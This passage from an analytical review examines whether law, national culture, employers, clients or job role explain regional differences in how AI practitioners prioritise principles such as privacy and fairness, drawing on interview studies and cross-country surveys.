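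The start-ups with GDPR experience were more likely to train staff about bias and to consider diversity in their training data, though neither difference was significant at the 0.05 level. This does not support the strong version of this second reading, which predicts that companies busy with the GDPR will neglect principles it barely covers, such as non-discrimination. In a weaker, more plausible version, the law may reduce privacy to encryption, consent boxes and documents without taking attention away from fairness.

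Which reading is right may not matter for the regional ranking. Ana could truthfully answer "privacy" when asked what she prioritises in defining requirements, because her template makes her write privacy requirements for every project. The GDPR could therefore explain why European analysts named privacy so often, even if it did not change what they value.

To find out whether working under the GDPR changes developers' priorities or only makes them comply, researchers would have to observe developers on projects that no privacy law covers. If Wanjiru moved from the German client's hiring tool to such a project and still cut every field the system didn't need, her work on the hiring tool would have changed her priorities. If she kept the extra fields in case they proved useful, she had only been complying with the GDPR.

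## Interviews and attitude studies on culture, employer and job role

Privacy policies and website code show what companies did under the GDPR, but researchers usually have to interview developers to learn why. In interviews, practitioners mention the law, but they also talk about national traditions, customers and, above all, their employers.

### Whom the interviews cover

The review by Deng and colleagues covers most of this evidence. Of its 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two used controlled experiments. About 80% of the studies (130) had participants in the United States, 62 in the United Kingdom or elsewhere in Europe, and nine in Asia. The review gives no count for Africa or Latin America, where most of the "other regions" respondents in Baldwin and colleagues' survey worked.

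A later passage in the review gives a much lower American share of participants, 38.42%, and a British share of 14.21%. These percentages match 73 and 27 out of 190, and the review includes 73 papers with American authors and about 27 with British authors. The percentages therefore probably reflect where the researchers worked, not where the participants did.

Interviews are a good way to find out why practitioners prioritise a principle, but a poor way to measure how common each reason is. Suppose one in ten practitioners in Kenya puts privacy first because a foreign client insists on it. If a researcher interviews 27 of them, there is a 94% chance that at least one has this reason. But if nine of the 27 give it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 52%. These calculations also assume that interviewees are chosen at random, which they rarely are.

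When German practitioners say they know about privacy because of the GDPR, we learn that the law is one reason they know about it. Researchers would have to ask large samples in Munich and Nairobi the same question to find out whether law is a more common reason in Munich.

### Law and national culture in practitioners' accounts

Some of the interviews support the legal explanation directly. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers didn't yet see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. According to Deng and colleagues, the main concern these developers did raise was privacy, because of laws such as the GDPR and the CCPA. Little other evidence connects the CCPA to developers' concerns. But the developers were usually thinking about software in general, not AI.

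Practitioners in Germany, Finland, Norway and several other European countries also attributed their familiarity with privacy and security to the GDPR. Deng and colleagues conclude that awareness of responsible AI is consistently higher in Europe, but in Baldwin and colleagues' results, familiarity was lower in Europe for every principle except privacy. The GDPR may have taught Europeans a lot about privacy without teaching them much about the other principles.

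In Australia, the government's voluntary AI ethics principles seem to have had a similar effect. Practitioners there linked these principles to their awareness of fairness, transparency and accountability. One of the studies the review cites for this, *Ethics in the Age of AI*, is weak support because its questionnaire listed the same principles as answer options. The other Australian studies are more relevant, and if they are right, official guidance can draw attention to a principle without creating a legal duty.

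The cultural explanations are more varied. Interviewees at German AI start-ups described norms that emphasised equity and privacy, and the works council tradition mentioned earlier. Norwegian practitioners emphasised fair results and giving users a voice in design, which the researchers linked to the country's tradition of participatory design. The GDPR applies in both countries, so it can't explain why practitioners describe different traditions. But neither tradition obviously explains why the European analysts ranked privacy and transparency highest. Equity and user participation would better fit a high ranking for fairness or democracy.

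Culture and law are also hard to separate in the case of works councils. They are a national tradition in Germany, and German law gives them a say when an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. A developer who considers workers' interests because the works council will ask about them is therefore influenced by both the tradition and the law.

For China, Deng and colleagues rely mainly on a 2023 study by the sociologist Di Di, who compared Chinese and American practitioners. The Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality. The Chinese practitioners were more optimistic and saw big data as a way to narrow income gaps between regions. Wider acceptance of government surveillance, including face recognition, seemed to make them less concerned about privacy.

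The review treats the Chinese practitioners' optimism as a sign of low awareness of responsible AI. That may be unfair, because narrowing the gap between rich and poor regions is also a kind of fairness. The Chinese and American practitioners may have cared about different inequalities. Several other studies found that Asian practitioners played down responsible AI, but these studies often attributed this to organisations that valued innovation over ethics, which is at least partly an explanation about employers.

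### What users in four countries chose

If culture explains developers' priorities, the public in the same countries should differ in similar ways. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, the experiment described earlier, allows a partial check. In it, 150 to 246 people in each country chose between pairs of AI systems.

Each system had only four of 11 principles. For example, one might protect users' data and explain its decisions, while the other was safe and energy-efficient. The researchers used about 9,100 choices to estimate each principle's weight, which is how much it added to a system's appeal compared with solidarity, the least popular principle.

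The table shows the six principles with the highest overall weights and how far each country's weight differed from the overall weight. An asterisk marks differences significant at the 0.05 level.

| Principle | Overall weight | United States | Germany | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.23 | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.14* | −0.15* |
| Justice and fairness | 0.18 | +0.05 | +0.04 | −0.01 | −0.08* |
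| Transparency | 0.16 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Trust | 0.15 | +0.10* | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.08* |
| Avoiding harm | 0.14 | −0.07 | +0.03 | +0.20* | −0.16* |
| Responsibility | 0.12 | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.06 | −0.07* |

These differences don't follow the strictness of privacy law. Germans and Americans gave privacy almost the same weight, although only the Germans have the GDPR. Australians gave it the most, although Australia's privacy law exempted most small businesses. The Chinese gave it the least, despite their country's comprehensive privacy law.

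The Chinese results may partly reflect the method. Participants in China came from a different online panel, and less consistent choices lower all the weights. But inconsistency alone wouldn't change the order of the weights, and in China fairness and transparency both outweighed privacy, though by small margins.

The weight people gave each principle also depended on the system's use. People who imagined a medical diagnosis gave avoiding harm 0.15 more weight than average, while those who imagined a loan application gave it 0.09 less and ranked fairness first. The weight of privacy didn't change significantly with the use. If developers adopt their users' priorities, teams building hospital and loan software in the same city would likely weigh harm and fairness differently, but perhaps not privacy.

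### Differences between countries and between individuals

The researchers also scored how well different models predicted the choices, where 0 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect prediction. A model with only the 11 principles scored 0.027. Letting the weights vary by country and use raised the score to 0.046. Sorting people into four types by their preferences, without using their country, raised it to 0.073.

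Differences between individuals were therefore larger than those between countries and uses combined. The comparison slightly favours the four types, because the model formed them from the same choices it then predicted. But the four types also did better on two standard measures that penalise extra complexity, and on the stricter one, the model did better with country and use left out altogether. All three scores are low, so much of what people chose remains unexplained.

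The country columns below are rough estimates, calculated by adding the published effect of each country to the model's baseline.

| Type of user | Whole sample | United States | Germany | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts privacy far ahead of everything else | 13% | 16% | 15% | 21% | 8% |
| Values most principles moderately | 32% | 29% | 30% | 27% | 26% |
| Cares little about any principle except responsibility | 47% | 50% | 40% | 35% | 64% |
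| Puts avoiding harm first | 8% | 5% | 14% | 17% | 3% |

All four types exist in every country, and only their proportions differ. The main survey had just eight analysts from "other regions". A random sample of eight Germans would include nobody of the privacy-first type about 27% of the time, and three or more about 11% of the time. Two groups that small could therefore look like different cultures even if both came from the same city.

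### Whether developers differ as their publics do

If developers share the values of the people around them, law may not be needed to explain their priorities. American and German users gave privacy similar weight, and in the main survey, North American and European analysts both put privacy first. An analyst in Boston could have done so because most people she knows care about privacy, whether or not the CCPA covers her employer.

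The parallel doesn't go much further. The experiment had no users in Africa or Latin America, so it can't show whether people there care less about privacy, as the analysts' answers suggest. In Reuel and colleagues' survey, executives in Asia, including China, selected privacy almost as often as executives in Europe, even though Chinese users gave it little weight. Large Asian companies may pay more attention to regulators and foreign customers than to public opinion at home.

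Law could also be a cause of cultural differences, because it may shape public attitudes to privacy. Since the GDPR took effect in 2018, Europeans have clicked through many consent notices and read about large fines for technology companies. A developer in Lyon might have come to value privacy as a citizen through these experiences, long before she wrote any requirements.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, gives some support to this reply. It includes regulation and people's awareness of AI policy among the influences on those attitudes, alongside national culture and trust in institutions. But it doesn't show that a privacy law has made anyone value privacy more. Anyone making this reply would also have to explain why Americans and Australians, without the GDPR, cared about privacy at least as much as Germans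 did.

Effective regulation might make people less inclined to choose a product for its privacy, because someone who trusts the authorities to punish misuse of data has less reason to look for protection in the product. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* similarly suggests that the largest group of users may leave ethics to institutions as long as someone is responsible when things go wrong.

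In survey results published by Stanford HAI, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 81% of Singaporeans and an average of 54% across the countries surveyed. People who give privacy a low weight may therefore not care about it, or they may think the state already protects it.

### Employers and clients

More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that companies give responsible AI less priority than other AI development. Practitioners say they have too few staff, short deadlines and managers who object when ethical work would delay a launch. The problem is worse in start-ups, which often have no specialist team and worry about surviving.

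More recent interviews suggest that these limits affect what engineers do more than what they value. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews by researchers led by Alessia Vlasceanu with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers easily identified problems such as unfair automated decisions and hard-to-explain systems. Many described safeguards they wanted to build but couldn't, because their employers rewarded speed and raising concerns could harm their careers. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency".

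If most engineers are in this position, employers could cause regional differences in practice even where engineers' values are the same. The Manchester researchers also describe "compliance theatre", which resembles the symbolic compliance mentioned earlier. Where compliance is of this kind, a new law could produce many more documents in Europe without greatly changing engineers' priorities or the systems they build.

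This conflict occurs in more than one country. Di and Nishikawa (2025), in *Navigating ethical boundaries*, interviewed 98 technology workers in China and the United States about clashes between their own principles and their companies' practices. They found three main responses: accepting that the market decides, compromising one's own ethics, and defending or criticising ethical guidelines. Workers in the two countries used these strategies differently. But because some workers act against their own values, their behaviour at work is an unreliable guide to their culture.

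A much larger survey, reported by Stanford HAI, provides some evidence about employers in different countries. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG asked 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI at work. In India, about 85% to 90% said their organisation supported AI strategy, training and governance, including clear policies, monitoring and data protection. Reported support was also high in Nigeria, Egypt and China, and among the lowest in Japan, South Korea and Portugal.

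This order doesn't match the countries' privacy laws. Portugal has the GDPR, while the main duties of India's new privacy law had not yet taken effect. The order matches the regional pattern of ethics audits in the main survey, but the same doubt about favourable answers applies. The respondents were employees in general rather than AI developers, and those in Nigeria were unusually urban and well educated.

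Clients also influence priorities. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which work on explainability gained support inside companies once customers asked for more transparent systems. In another study, German practitioners said their formal requirements for explainability came from regulation, client demands, risk management and internal ethics policies. When all four apply to a project, the people working on it may not know which one made transparency a priority.

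Many practitioners also mention the risk of breaking current or future rules to persuade managers to pay for ethical work, and this works best in companies that already have legal and compliance departments. Suppose Ana, the analyst at the hiring-software company, wants two weeks to check whether its product treats women unfairly. Her manager refuses until she mentions the EU AI Act. If an interviewer later asks why the company tests for bias, the manager will say "the law" and Ana will say "fairness". Both answers are accurate, because Ana was already concerned about fairness but needed the law to persuade her manager. Interviews, like surveys, can therefore overstate or understate the law's effect, depending on who answers.

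### Job role

People with different jobs can disagree about the principles even when they live under the same laws. According to Deng and colleagues' summary of a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, the American public gave transparency, accountability and privacy higher priority than AI practitioners did. Practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of a system's performance, while the public leaned towards safety and privacy. The make-up of the practitioner sample explained only a small part of the gap between the two groups.

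There are also large gaps between American AI experts and the general public. In 2024 Pew Research Center surveys, reported by Stanford HAI, 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of adults. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. The two groups agreed about elections, where only 11% of experts and 9% of adults expected a positive effect. Yet North American analysts ranked democracy below privacy and transparency. They may share the public's worry about elections but see no connection to their own product, such as a tool for sorting invoices.

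These gaps count against the simplest cultural explanation, that developers share the views of their own public, but they don't rule out a weaker one. If developers everywhere care somewhat less about privacy than their own public does, those in a privacy-minded country will still care more than those elsewhere. To test this, researchers would have to ask practitioners and the public the same questions in several countries, including some in Africa and Latin America.

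Job role may also help to explain why survey results differ. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities and state that privacy came first in all of them, although Khan and colleagues' own figures put transparency first and privacy third. Practitioners gave fairness and transparency high priority in two of the surveys, but put reliability, safety and accountability ahead of them in the other two.

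Deng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in setting and in the people each survey recruited. Such differences could also produce disagreement between regions within one survey, even among analysts with the same job title.
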